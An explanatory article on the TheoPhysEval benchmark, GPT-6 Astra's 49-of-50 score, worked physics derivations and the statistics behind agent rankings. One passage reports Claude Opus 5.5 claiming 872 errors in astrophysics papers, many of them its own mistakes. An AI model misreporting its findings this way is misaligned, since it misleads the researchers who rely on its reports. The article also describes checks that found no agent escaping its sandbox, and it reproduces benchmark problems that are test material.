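# Can an AI that solved 49 of 50 physics problems drive discovery in physics?

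## What a discovery in physics requires, and how the question arose in 2026

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Physicists in India, the United States and several other countries assembled it in 2026 to test how well AI systems can do research-level calculations without human help. A world expert would need about a day for a typical problem. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released the month before, solved 49 of the 50.

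The result raised the question of whether a system that solves problems set by physicists can also make discoveries in physics, which the test could not answer. Chandra and colleagues concluded that the best systems now calculate as well as world experts, even in specialised areas. But they also observed that none had yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own, and this puzzled them. In mathematics, by contrast, AI had already solved several famous open problems.

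### Theorists and experimenters

Physicists try to describe how the universe behaves, and they divide the work. Experimenters build instruments and take measurements. Smidt (2026), in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, gives two examples of such instruments. Some detectors hold thousands of tons of liquid argon to try to catch a trace of a neutrino, a particle that passes through almost everything. The observatory LIGO registers ripples in spacetime a thousand times smaller than the width of a proton. She argues that what engineers can build limits the questions anyone can ask, long before the first measurement.

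Theorists work with mathematics, on paper and on computers. They look for equations that account for existing measurements, and they work out what those equations imply for situations nobody has measured yet. Often they start from an accepted theory and derive its consequences, such as how a fluid breaks into streaks as it passes over a plate, or how a material changes from one phase to another. Theoretical research has historically needed less money than experiments, which, as Chandra and colleagues note, has had an equalising effect on the field. It is also so specialised that they doubt any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems.

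A theory in physics has to describe the universe we live in, so a physicist needs more than the correct proof that would complete a mathematician's work. A theory can be free of contradictions, with every calculation correct, and still not describe our universe.

### Five steps

A discovery in theoretical physics involves five kinds of work:

1. choosing a question worth asking;
2. forming a theory that might answer it, or picking one that already exists;
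3. turning the question into a definite calculation;
4. carrying out the calculation and checking it;
5. testing the outcome against nature.

Chandra and colleagues describe much the same research process up to the calculation, except that they put the theory before the questions. They say the main aim of the field is to construct theories of the physical world. Physicists then have to ask the right high-level questions about a theory and convert them into something they can compute, so a calculation with a checkable answer comes only late in the process. Physicists also revisit earlier steps. If a calculation turns out to be too hard, a good researcher goes back and finds a simpler problem that is just as interesting.

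The physicist John Sous says in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter and which form of a question makes sense to tackle. Physicists throw away almost everything about a problem and try to keep the part that counts. Sous gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange pattern in the way electrons carry current through a thin layer in a strong magnetic field. No computer could solve the equations for a vast number of electrons all pushing on one another, so Laughlin guessed the form of the solution, using its symmetry and its behaviour in limiting cases as a guide. The guess was right, and he won a Nobel Prize for it.

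### One case: general relativity and the eclipse of 1919

Albert Einstein's theory of gravity passed through all five steps, and the historical record of each is good.

The question came from a conflict between two theories. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 ruled out any influence that travels faster than light, but in Isaac Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance. Both theories worked very well where physicists had tested them. No experiment required physicists to resolve the conflict, but Einstein decided it was worth years of his time.

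Einstein worked on the theory from 1907 to November 1915. He started from the observation that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and ended with equations in which mass and energy curve space and time. Planets and rays of light follow the straightest paths that the curvature allows. To write the equations, he needed a geometry of curved spaces that most physicists had never learned, and his friend the mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped him with it.

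To test the finished equations, Einstein had to find a situation in which his theory's predictions differed from Newton's by an amount that a telescope could detect. One such situation occurs when starlight grazes the edge of the Sun on its way to Earth. The Sun bends the ray slightly, so the star appears a little out of place. To make the calculation manageable, he treated the Sun as a perfectly round mass with nothing else nearby.

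The rest was ordinary calculation. The angle of bending is 4GM/(c²R), where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity, M and R are the mass and radius of the Sun, and c is the speed of light. This gives 1.75 arcseconds, or about one two-thousandth of a degree. Newton's theory gives exactly half of that, about 0.87 arcseconds, if one treats light as a stream of fast particles. Einstein had published a figure close to the Newtonian one in 1911, when he had part of the theory but not yet the curvature of space. His arithmetic was correct, but the theory was incomplete, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed that.

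Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's new equations gave that number in 1915, but it was a fact he already knew. Testing the bending of starlight required new observations, which were possible only during a total eclipse, when the Moon covers the Sun and stars close to its edge become visible. A German expedition had travelled to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. If it had succeeded, its measurements would have contradicted the figure Einstein then believed.

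On 29 May 1919 two British parties photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun, one from the island of Príncipe off West Africa, where Arthur Eddington led the work, and one from Sobral in Brazil. The astronomers compared the plates with night-time photographs of the same stars to measure how much the Sun had bent their light. The Príncipe plates gave 1.61 arcseconds, and a small telescope at Sobral gave 1.98. The larger telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to Newton's figure, but its images were blurred and the astronomers set them aside. They announced in November that Einstein's prediction had held. Sixty years later a team at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the blurred plates with modern equipment and got 1.55. Testing the prediction against nature had therefore also required the astronomers to judge which measurements to trust.

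The figures 0.87 and 1.75 are each the correct answer to a well-posed problem, the first in Newton's theory and the second in Einstein's. A perfect calculator would have produced either one, but no one could have told from the calculations alone which the photographs would show.

TheoPhysEval tests the ability to carry out a calculation and, in part, to set one up. Each problem states what to compute, often very tersely, and the solver must find a method, usually by adapting one from the research literature. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. Solving them requires familiarity with current research, but not great originality or new theory.

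### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. The best ones can answer questions, write computer code and work through long arguments, but on its own a language model only produces text. To do research it needs a harness, which is software that connects it to tools such as web search and a computer for running code, returns the results to it, and keeps it going until the task is finished. Chandra and colleagues call the model and harness together an agent. Astra worked inside OpenAI's harness, Codex, so the score of 49 reflects both. The harness matters because many of the 50 problems have no neat formula for an answer, and an agent can write a program for the numerical work, run it, and fix it when it fails.

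A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Language models learn from most of the internet, so a model may answer a published physics problem correctly because it has memorised the solution. The physicists behind TheoPhysEval therefore asked colleagues for results that had never appeared in print. A benchmark can also become saturated, when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. By November, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, who had started the project, had ruled out a second version. He explained to the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) also reports that Raju slept badly for a couple of nights after he saw the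 result.

### From mathematics to physics, autumn 2026

The question about physics followed a series of AI results in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Two days later *Scientific American* published Howlett's *The summer AI ate math*, and on 5 October Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described grief and anger among mathematicians. On 6 October, according to the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers, which it said solved over 300 important open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been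 unproven for 167 years. Ifeng's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check line by line, and that it passed this check.

Within a week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, physicists had begun to ask whether AI could drive discovery in their own field. Sous posed the question on 14 September. Published scores still looked reassuringly low then, with the best models solving about a third of the problems on one research-level physics benchmark. But he and his co-authors had experts re-grade such tests and found that many of the faults were in the benchmarks. The TheoPhysEval paper appeared the next month and gave further reason to doubt the low scores.

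The press took up the matter in November, and writers asked different questions. On 17 November, after interviewing Raju and half a dozen other theorists, Kagan-Kans asked in the newsletter *Understanding AI*, "AI can now do the calculations. What's left for theoretical physicists?" This question is about the division of labour between AI and physicists. He answered cautiously that physics is tied to the real world through experiment, and that its most open questions are so open that nobody can say how quickly AI will help with them.

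*The New York Times* followed in late November and asked whether AI would change physics as it had changed mathematics. Its article opens with Janna Levin, a theoretical astrophysicist at Barnard College, who wants to finish a project before an AI can and would not describe it in detail for fear that somebody might type it into a model. Other physicists in the article expect AI to be a powerful tool but not to replace them, because observations and experiments are still needed to determine which consistent theories are true.

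Other outlets quickly translated and retold the article, and its message changed. Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*, a Portuguese translation published on 29 November under Kenneth Chang's byline, presents physicists as racing AI to solve the mysteries of the universe. A Greek retelling the next day, Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026), put the need for experiments in its headline. The Russian site InoSMI changed the message most. The headline of its translation, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (2026), describes a field of knowledge in which AI is powerless and only people can work. The title in the browser tab is much milder, a question about whether physics is next after mathematics. (InoSMI also names Katrina Miller at the head of the text and Chang in the page's data.) The translated text does not support the harsher headline.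 It reports the result of 49 out of 50 and quotes a Harvard physicist who also leads research at Google and wishes he were a graduate student now.

In *حل 49 من 50 مسألة.. هل يقود الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى اكتشاف*, an article of about 30 November, Sky News Arabia asked the most demanding question, whether AI tools could lead to a discovery that changes our understanding of nature. According to the article's summary, they can help researchers with complex calculations, but that question remains open. An agent could become indispensable to every theorist in the world, which would largely answer Kagan-Kans, and still not make such a discovery. A discovery on the scale of general relativity requires somebody or something to develop a theory, as Einstein did between 1907 and 1915, and then somebody to test it by observation, as astronomers did by photographing stars.

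## How the 50-problem test was built, run and scored

TheoPhysEval began with a problem that Suvrat Raju had solved but never published. In the spring of 2026 he gave it to a leading AI model. Its answer was wrong but close, and Huxiu reports that it reached the right one after a few hints. The model did better than Raju had expected. He and a colleague decided to repeat the experiment with many problems and no hints.

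The organisers spent about half a year collecting small, unpublished results from other physicists. New models came out during that time, and the organisers had to make the problems harder with each generation.

### What counted as a suitable problem

Each problem had to be at the level of real research, hard enough that a world expert would need a day to solve it and a specialist in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Its answer had to be unpublished and definite enough for a grader to check.

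Some contributors found unpublished answers in their own notes. Others changed the parameters of a published calculation, so that the method was in the literature but the answer was not. Contributors either gave up a possible publication or had to "undertake a small research project just for us", as Raju put it in a remark quoted by Kagan-Kans.

A problem about particles in a swirling fluid is an example of such a change. In 2024, three of the contributors published a study of heavy particles near a pair of vortices that circle each other. The test problem changes how quickly the flow weakens with distance and how the particles start their motion. A solver can learn the method from the 2024 paper but has to redo the simulation.

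The 50 problems cover 11 themes, with between two and seven problems in each.

| Theme | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical physics | 5 | Which starting points lead heavy particles into a trap near two circling vortices |
| Stochastic processes and biological physics | 5 | The best strategy in a game where two players hide in three holes and take turns to bomb one |
| Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics | 3 | The strain below which a model of glass never yields |
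| Lattice theories | 3 | The energy of electrons that hop around a 16 × 16 grid and repel one another |
| Quantum phases of matter | 5 | The lowest energy of 18 interacting spins |
| Electronic structure | 4 | The density of electrons at the nucleus of a boron atom |
| Quantum field theory | 7 | Whether two complicated theories are different descriptions of the same physics |
| Particle physics | 2 | How fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid |
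| Scattering amplitudes | 5 | Whether a new series for π converges faster than an older one |
| Holography and entanglement | 5 | The Page time of a black string |
| Gravitation and cosmology | 6 | How much an energy measurement fluctuates for an observer one light year from the source |

The prompts also vary widely in length. The black string prompt is two sentences long, while the boron prompt runs to more than a page and includes required tolerances, a list of papers and a form for the numbers.

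### Turning formulas into numbers

Theorists often want a formula as the answer, but formulas are hard to grade because two correct ones can look different. Chandra and colleagues therefore made the answers numerical. The solver still has to derive the formula, but then inserts values the organisers chose and reports the resulting number.

One of the problems concerns computer simulations of a fluid under shear, in which a friction-like term draws off the heat that the shearing produces. The solver has to find how one part of this term, α₁, changes with time t, given its initial value C₀ and its initial rate of change C₁. The answer is

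α₁(t) = (C₀ + ct) / (1 + 2C₀t + ct²), where c = C₁ + 2C₀².

(This formula is this reference's own working.) Another physicist might write it as half the derivative of a logarithm, and a grader would need algebra to see that the two agree. With C₀ = 0.75, C₁ = 0.25 and t = 2, every correct version gives 0.368, which a computer can immediately compare with the reference answer.

Some problems combine several results into one number. In one on scattering, the solver finds two coefficients, multiplies one by 108 and the other by 67, and reports the sum, so a mistake in either will normally make the sum wrong. A few prompts were ambiguous. One about wormholes, for example, does not specify how to normalise a certain charge, and physicists use more than one convention. The grading allowed for the conventions the agents used.

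Two of these "turn-the-crank" problems give an idea of how much work can remain once a solver sees roughly what to do.

### A black-hole problem in four steps

Black holes slowly give off radiation, as Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s. In 1993 the physicist Don Page considered how strongly this radiation should be entangled with what remains of the black hole. Entanglement is a quantum link between two systems that share a history, and physicists measure its strength by an entropy. If black holes obey quantum mechanics, this entropy rises at first but must stop rising at some point, called the Page time. Theorists care about the Page time because in Hawking's original calculation the entropy never stopped rising.

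The test problem is to find the Page time for a simplified black hole. The black hole is stretched into a string and lies in a curved four-dimensional spacetime called anti-de Sitter space. Two walls, called branes, bound the space. Each leans 18 degrees from the vertical, and they meet at an edge called the defect.

In a spacetime of this kind, entropy is proportional to an area. To find the entropy, the solver looks for the surface with the smallest area between given boundaries, like a soap film spanning a wire loop. One candidate runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays the same. The other runs through the interior of the black hole, from the defect on one side of the horizon to the defect on the other, and its area grows because the interior keeps stretching. The smaller of the two areas determines the entropy.

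The solution takes four steps:

1. write down the geometry of the black string and the branes in four dimensions;
2. find the smallest surface from the defect to a brane, and its area;
3. find the smallest surface through the horizon, and how its area grows with time;
4. find the time at which the two areas are equal.

Both areas are infinite because the surfaces extend to the edge of the space, so the solver has to work with the difference between the two areas. The middle steps need a computer. None of the steps needs a new idea, and very similar calculations are in the literature, but there are many chances to make a mistake. Only two of the five agents in the test got the right answer.

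### A population problem worked in full

All five agents solved the microbe problem (2a in Chandra and colleagues' paper) both with and without web search, so it is one of the easier ones. Chandra and colleagues do not include a derivation, and suggest that readers who want one get it from a model that solved the problem. The derivation here was written for this reference.

A population of microbes grows in an environment that is sometimes kind to it and sometimes harsh. Its abundance X follows the equation

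dX = X[1 − (X/K)^θ] dt + √σ X dW.

The first term describes growth that slows down as X approaches a level set by K, and θ determines how sharply the slowdown sets in. In the second term, dW stands for a small random kick at each instant, and σ sets the strength of the kicks.

The problem compares θ = 1 with θ = 2. In both cases, K and σ are set so that the abundance has a long-run mean of 1 and variance of 1. A biologist then takes a sample of volume V. The number of cells in it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent items, with mean VX. The biologist detects the species if the sample contains at least one cell. V₁ and V₂ are the smallest volumes that give a 95 per cent chance of detection for θ = 1 and θ = 2. The answer is the ratio V₂/V₁, to one decimal place.

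**The long-run distribution.** After a long time the population settles into a steady pattern of fluctuation, with a probability density p(x) that no longer changes. In that state the growth term and the random kicks balance at every x, so that no probability flows towards larger or smaller abundances. For this equation the balance requires

p(x) ∝ (1/x²) exp{ ∫ (2/(σx)) [1 − (x/K)^θ] dx }.

The integral is (2/σ) ln x − (2/(σθ))(x/K)^θ, and therefore

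p(x) ∝ x^(2/σ − 2) exp[ −(2/(σθ)) (x/K)^θ ].

When θ = 1, the density is a gamma distribution whose variance is the square of its mean divided by 2/σ − 1. The mean and variance are both 1, so 2/σ − 1 = 1, which gives σ = 1. The mean is K(1 − σ/2), so K = 2. The density is therefore p(x) = e^(−x).

When the abundance is x, a sample of volume V contains no cells with probability e^(−Vx). The average of this over all abundances is

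∫₀^∞ e^(−Vx) e^(−x) dx = 1/(1 + V).

The chance of detection is therefore V/(1 + V). It reaches 0.95 at V₁ = 19.

**The case θ = 2.** Now p(x) ∝ x^(s−1) e^(−bx²), where s = 2/σ − 1 and b = 1/(σK²). A mean of 1 and a variance of 1 imply that the average of x² is 2. For this density the average of x² is s/(2b), so b = s/4. The condition on the mean then becomes

(s/2) [Γ(s/2) / Γ((s+1)/2)]² = 2,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The equation has no neat solution, but a computer quickly finds s ≈ 0.589. This gives σ ≈ 1.26, b ≈ 0.147 and K ≈ 2.32.

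The average of e^(−Vx) has no simple formula either. But for a large sample, e^(−Vx) is tiny unless x is close to zero, where the factor e^(−bx²) is almost exactly 1. Without that factor, the probability that the sample is empty is about 0.565 V^(−0.589), which equals 0.05 at V₂ ≈ 61.3. Omitting the factor changes V₂ by less than one part in ten thousand.

The ratio is 61.3/19, or about **3.2**.

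A solver who looked only at the mean and variance would have answered 1, because both are the same in the two populations. The populations differ in how often the species is very rare, which is when a sample misses it. As x approaches zero, the density rises without limit for θ = 2 but levels off at 1 for θ = 1. Every step in the solution uses textbook mathematics, but the solver has to put the steps together and notice when the problem needs a numerical calculation instead of a formula.

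### Two tracks and a single run

Each agent received a problem as one prompt and then worked alone. It ran on a rented virtual computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory, less than most laptops have. It could write and run its own programs there.

On the realistic track, the agent could also search the web. Chandra and colleagues consider this track the better guide for physicists who want an assistant, because researchers look things up. On the isolated track, they switched off internet access, except for the connection to the model, to see how much physics the agent could reproduce without help. The agents worked inside sealed software containers, and an automated check of their activity logs found no sign that any had escaped.

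The organisers set no limit on cost or on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If an agent had not finished a problem after 8 hours, they stopped it and recorded no answer. They allowed 20 hours in total for the electronic-structure problems, in which the results of one feed into the next.

Each agent attempted the full set only once on each track, to save time and money. Chandra and colleagues caution that a second attempt could give a slightly different score, because models' output varies somewhat from run to run. They also report using AI agents, including Astra, to write the evaluation code and help analyse the results.

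### Scores and costs

The test compared five agents. Astra and Opus 5.5 use flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Google's faster and cheaper line. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 are Chinese models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

| Agent | Harness | Solved, realistic track | Solved, isolated track | Cost, realistic (USD) | Cost, isolated (USD) |
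|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 46 | 116.28 | 95.20 |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 46 | 240.43 | 275.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 | 31 | 95.01 | 90.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 | 37.42 | 36.23 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 | 180 for both tracks | |

Astra's 50 attempts on the realistic track cost USD 116.28, or about USD 2.33 each. Opus cost about twice as much per problem, and DeepSeek cost about 75 cents.

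DeepSeek cost a third as much as Astra on the realistic track, even though it went through just over a billion tokens, 27 times as many. Most of these tokens were repeats, because an agent feeds its earlier work back into the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text that the model has just processed. But DeepSeek also wrote 25 times as much new text as Astra, and it solved 22 fewer problems.

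The difference between the scores with and without web search is within what chance could produce in a single run. This is surprising because many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, and most of those prompts do not include the formulas. One problem asks for the allowed frequencies of a wave in an exotic spacetime from a 2016 paper. A human could not start it without the paper, because the prompt uses the paper's notation without explaining it. Astra solved it both with and without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can reproduce key formulas from it.

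Without web search, Astra failed three problems that it had solved with web search. They concerned fluid flow over a plate, the motion of a charged particle that acts on itself, and a pair of quantum field theories. Astra wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. On each of the three, it used less than a fifth of the tokens it had used on the realistic track, so it seems to have stopped early rather than worked through to a wrong result.

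### How the other agents went wrong

On the realistic track, Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved, plus three that no other agent did. Those three are the whole difference between Astra's score and Opus's, and Opus failed each for a different reason.

One was the problem about particles near two vortices, where Opus found the 2024 paper and used its starting conditions instead of those in the prompt. It got the problem right on the isolated track, where it could not look up the paper. In the problem about series for π, it reached a wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges. In a quantum field theory problem, it repeatedly hit the limit on how much text it could produce at once and never delivered an answer. It solved that problem on the isolated track too.

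The remaining agents, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek, made more mistakes, some of which an expert would have spotted immediately. All three made mistakes on the black-string problem. With web search, Gemini and GLM took formulas from a paper on a very similar set-up, but the formulas were for five dimensions and the problem has four. Without web search, all three calculated the lengths of curves when they needed the areas of surfaces. A physicist who pictured the situation would have noticed this mistake, though it is understandable up to a point, because many of the standard examples in this field have three spacetime dimensions, where the smallest surface is a curve.

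On both tracks, GLM wrongly treated the problem about waves in an exotic spacetime as equivalent to another one. DeepSeek started from the wrong set of solutions on the isolated track but answered correctly on the realistic one.

GLM was the only agent that did better without the web, solving five more problems. Four of these were the linked problems on electronic structure. GLM got all four right on the isolated track, but on the realistic track a sign error early in the analysis made all four answers wrong. The lack of web search did little harm on these problems because the prompts came with the main reference papers attached.

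Chandra and colleagues expect that even the weakest agents would do much better with a physicist who reviewed their work and asked for corrections. They ran DeepSeek and GLM in harnesses that other companies had built for their own models, so a different combination might have raised those scores.

### The problem that no agent solved

The one problem that Astra missed on the realistic track gave the agents a picture of a curve and asked them to find an equation for it, the reverse of the usual task of calculating a curve from an equation. The equation could have at most five terms, with round coefficients between −1000 and 1000. It had to be autonomous, meaning its rule does not change with time, and could contain no derivatives above first order.

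Chandra and colleagues give this solution:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

Most physicists would not think of it as an ordinary differential equation. The symbol D^(1/5) stands for a derivative of order one-fifth. A derivative of order 1 gives the slope of a curve at one moment. Mathematicians have also defined derivatives of fractional order, which lie between the curve and its slope and depend on all the curve's values since the start. The term f(t − 1) is a delay, which makes the change at each moment depend on the value one unit of time earlier. The condition that no derivative may have an order above 1 allows orders of one-fifth and one-third, but few readers would take it as a hint to consider fractional orders.

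Because of the delay, the solution also depends on the values of f before t = 0. Those values are all −1.1, so the last two terms cancel until t = 1 (500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0), but not afterwards. The picture shows only t = 0 to t = 5, so a solver has to guess the earlier values as well as the equation.

Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution plays on the phrase "differential equation" and that the problem might seem unfair. They kept it because physicists sometimes have to work out an underlying process from imprecise data, and may have to relax their assumptions along the way. The person who sets such a problem also knows more than the agent that has to solve it. Anyone can pick an odd equation and plot its curve, but the solver has to search through a huge number of possible equations.

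This problem could not be given a single numerical answer, because other equations also fit the curve. The organisers would have accepted any equation whose curve looked right, but they received none. Astra's attempt cost 42 cents, well below its average, and Opus's cost USD 16.72. In a private chat outside the official test, Astra suggested that the equation would need fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

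### How the experts came to correct their own answers

The score of 49 followed lower ones. At a colloquium in September, Raju presented preliminary results in which the leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems. When he and his colleagues first graded Astra on the complete set, it scored in the high eighties, which means 43 or 44 correct answers out of 50. Opus was close behind.

According to Kagan-Kans, Raju and his colleagues gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes. Astra instead reported errors in the experts' solutions. The team took these back to the physicists, who in several cases found subtle errors in their own calculations. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin has ruefully admitted that he was one of them. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Raju describing how the score then gradually rose to 98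 per cent as the experts revised their answers.

Five or six reference answers must have changed for the score to move that far. Each corrected answer agreed with Astra's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reported that older physics benchmarks had also contained incorrect reference solutions. With TheoPhysEval, however, the agent taking the test raised the first objections. Tabarrok observed that the AI's answers had become a standard for judging the experts whose answers were supposed to be the standard for judging it.

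## What a score of 49 out of 50 shows

Astra's 49 correct answers came from a single run, and physicists corrected five or six of the reference answers while grading it. The score could therefore partly reflect luck or the way the corrections were made. Leaked answers or memorised papers could also have raised it. On CritPt, another benchmark of research-level physics, OpenAI's models scored only about 32 per cent in the same season.

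### Luck in a single run

Suppose Astra can solve a certain share of all problems like the 50 in the test. In any one run it may do a little better or worse than that. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed score, and the Wilson interval is a version that works well for scores close to 100 per cent. For k correct answers out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent interval is

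[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives 89.5 to 99.6 per cent for Astra's 49 out of 50, and 81 to 97 per cent for Opus's 46. (The intervals and probabilities here are this reference's own calculations.)

Astra and Opus attempted the same problems, so their results can be compared problem by problem. Astra solved everything that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to go to either agent, and the chance of one agent winning all three would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 per cent. Luck could therefore easily explain the difference. Astra would have needed to win six such problems, and lose none, to bring the chance down to 3 per cent. Astra beat Gemini on 15 problems and lost to it on none, which luck cannot plausibly explain.

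Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems on at least one track, and Opus solved 48. The problem that only Astra solved is about series for π. Chandra and colleagues later found that the prompts for this problem and one other had left a convention open, although Opus's mistake was about how fast a series converges.

Other benchmarks also have trouble ranking the top systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored released runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scores of neighboring agents in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the tests.

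The Wilson formula assumes that the 50 problems are independent, random draws from a larger stock, but they were neither independent nor random. The organisers invited experts they knew. Some of the problems are linked, so one mistake can make several answers wrong, as GLM's sign error did. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger than the formula gives.

The choice of problems also limits what the 98 per cent applies to. Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish important results instead of donating them, and they found that some fields rarely produce hard calculations with checkable answers. The score is evidence about calculations for which a method already exists. Agents do much worse at open-ended research. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), they wrote 135 follow-up papers, and none met all the conditions scientists had set.

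### Corrections to the answer key

The recheck that Chandra and colleagues describe covered problems Astra seemed to have failed. Where Astra and the expert agreed, the problem counted as solved, and nobody had an obvious reason to look again. This kind of recheck can raise Astra's score but not lower it, because it adds a point when the expert was wrong and Astra was right but doesn't remove one when both made the same mistake.

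Two people who make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will almost never get the same wrong number, so a shared error would usually need a shared cause. Both might have used a published formula that contains a mistake, or the expert might have had help from an AI. Some contributors did use AI tools to solve their own problems. If one of them accepted a model's mistake, a similar model might later repeat it and get full marks.

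Someone could look for errors that Astra and the experts both made by solving a sample of the problems on which they agreed, without seeing either solution. There are probably few such errors. The experts made five or six mistakes that Astra did not, and if they made two more that Astra also made, its score would be 47, or 94 per cent.

The evidence for Astra on the disputed problems is strong. The contributors were specialists in the calculations they had submitted, and they had no wish to find mistakes in them. According to Raju, whom Tabarrok quotes, the errors were "buried deep inside their calculations". The experts found faulty steps in their own notes, which they would not have done if they had merely given in to a confident argument. After they fixed those steps, their calculations gave the numbers that Astra had already submitted.

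The experts' own check was essential because AI systems also report errors that do not exist. In November, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind the agent that came second on TheoPhysEval, had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own errors. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked one of them, Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the claims. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper about the chemical make-up of galaxies, which said its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but backed by evidence and not an error. That dispute was about interpretation, whereas those in TheoPhysEval were about definite numbers, which are easier to settle.

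The organisers also decided which answers to reopen and which conventions to accept, so their interests matter. One of the two coordinators, Praneeth Netrapalli, is at Google DeepMind. If his affiliation had biased the grading, it would probably have favoured Google's agent, but that agent came third, 12 problems behind Opus, and OpenAI's agent won.

### Leaked answers and memorised papers

As far as the organisers know, none of the 50 answers was public when the agents ran. A solution to one of the holography problems appeared in print only after the experiments were finished. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools. A company that runs a chatbot may train later models on the problems that users type into it.

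The disputed problems are good evidence against a leak, at least for those five or six. If Astra had used the expert's answers, it would have repeated the expert's mistakes, but it gave the correct number each time.

Chandra and colleagues are probably right that the agents did almost as well without web search because they had memorised relevant papers. The five agents solved 35.4 problems on average with web search and 34.8 without it. Excluding GLM, which did better without the web, the average fell from 39 to 37, still a small drop for problems that rely so heavily on the literature. An agent could have derived some of the missing formulas, but not the private notation of the 2016 paper on waves in an exotic spacetime.

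The test would be worthless if the agents had memorised the answers, but remembering formulas from a paper only gets them started on these solutions, and human experts remember formulas too. Since memory still helps, the score is a poor guide to how Astra would do in a field where there is little to remember.

### Why CritPt showed 32 per cent

CritPt is a set of 70 challenges that physicists wrote to cover most research areas in physics. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported a score of 32.29 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. In mid-September, Sous wrote that GPT-6 Astra did no better. Chandra and colleagues had read through CritPt's problems and thought their own were harder on average, which made the higher scores on TheoPhysEval hard to explain.

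Sous and his colleagues, most of them at Yale, found that the explanation was mainly how CritPt was scored. Outsiders cannot see its official solutions, and its scoring service reports only a total, so they could not tell which answers it had rejected. The team therefore asked specialists to solve 56 of the 70 challenges and graded GPT-5.6-Sol against those solutions.

The team gave the model four attempts at each question and reported two figures. Mean@4 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@4 is the share of questions that the model gets right at least once. A question solved in one attempt out of four counts as a quarter of a question in mean@4 and a whole question in pass@4. A physicist who asks once should expect the mean@4 rate. The higher pass@4 rate is useful only to somebody who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. TheoPhysEval gave each agent one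 attempt per problem, so its scores should be compared with mean@4.

With the wording of the challenges unchanged, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.59 per cent on mean@4 and 87.50 per cent on pass@4. The specialists also found that 21 of the 56 challenges were flawed. They repaired 19 and dropped two. On the remaining 54, the model scored 87.50 per cent on mean@4 and 94.44 per cent on pass@4.

One of the repaired challenges is to find the lowest energy of a small lattice of interacting spins. The prompt gives the strength of the interaction but not the formula for the energy. Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the formula multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, and a solver who did everything correctly could be marked wrong for using a different convention from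 the answer key.

Most of the rise came before any such repair. Sous and his colleagues attribute it to differences in evaluation, but they also ran the model in Codex with tools and did not measure how much that helped. They left out 14 challenges because they lacked time and expertise, and those could be harder than the rest. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt at those 14, its mean@4 on the full 70 would be about 66 per cent by this reference's calculation, twice the published score.

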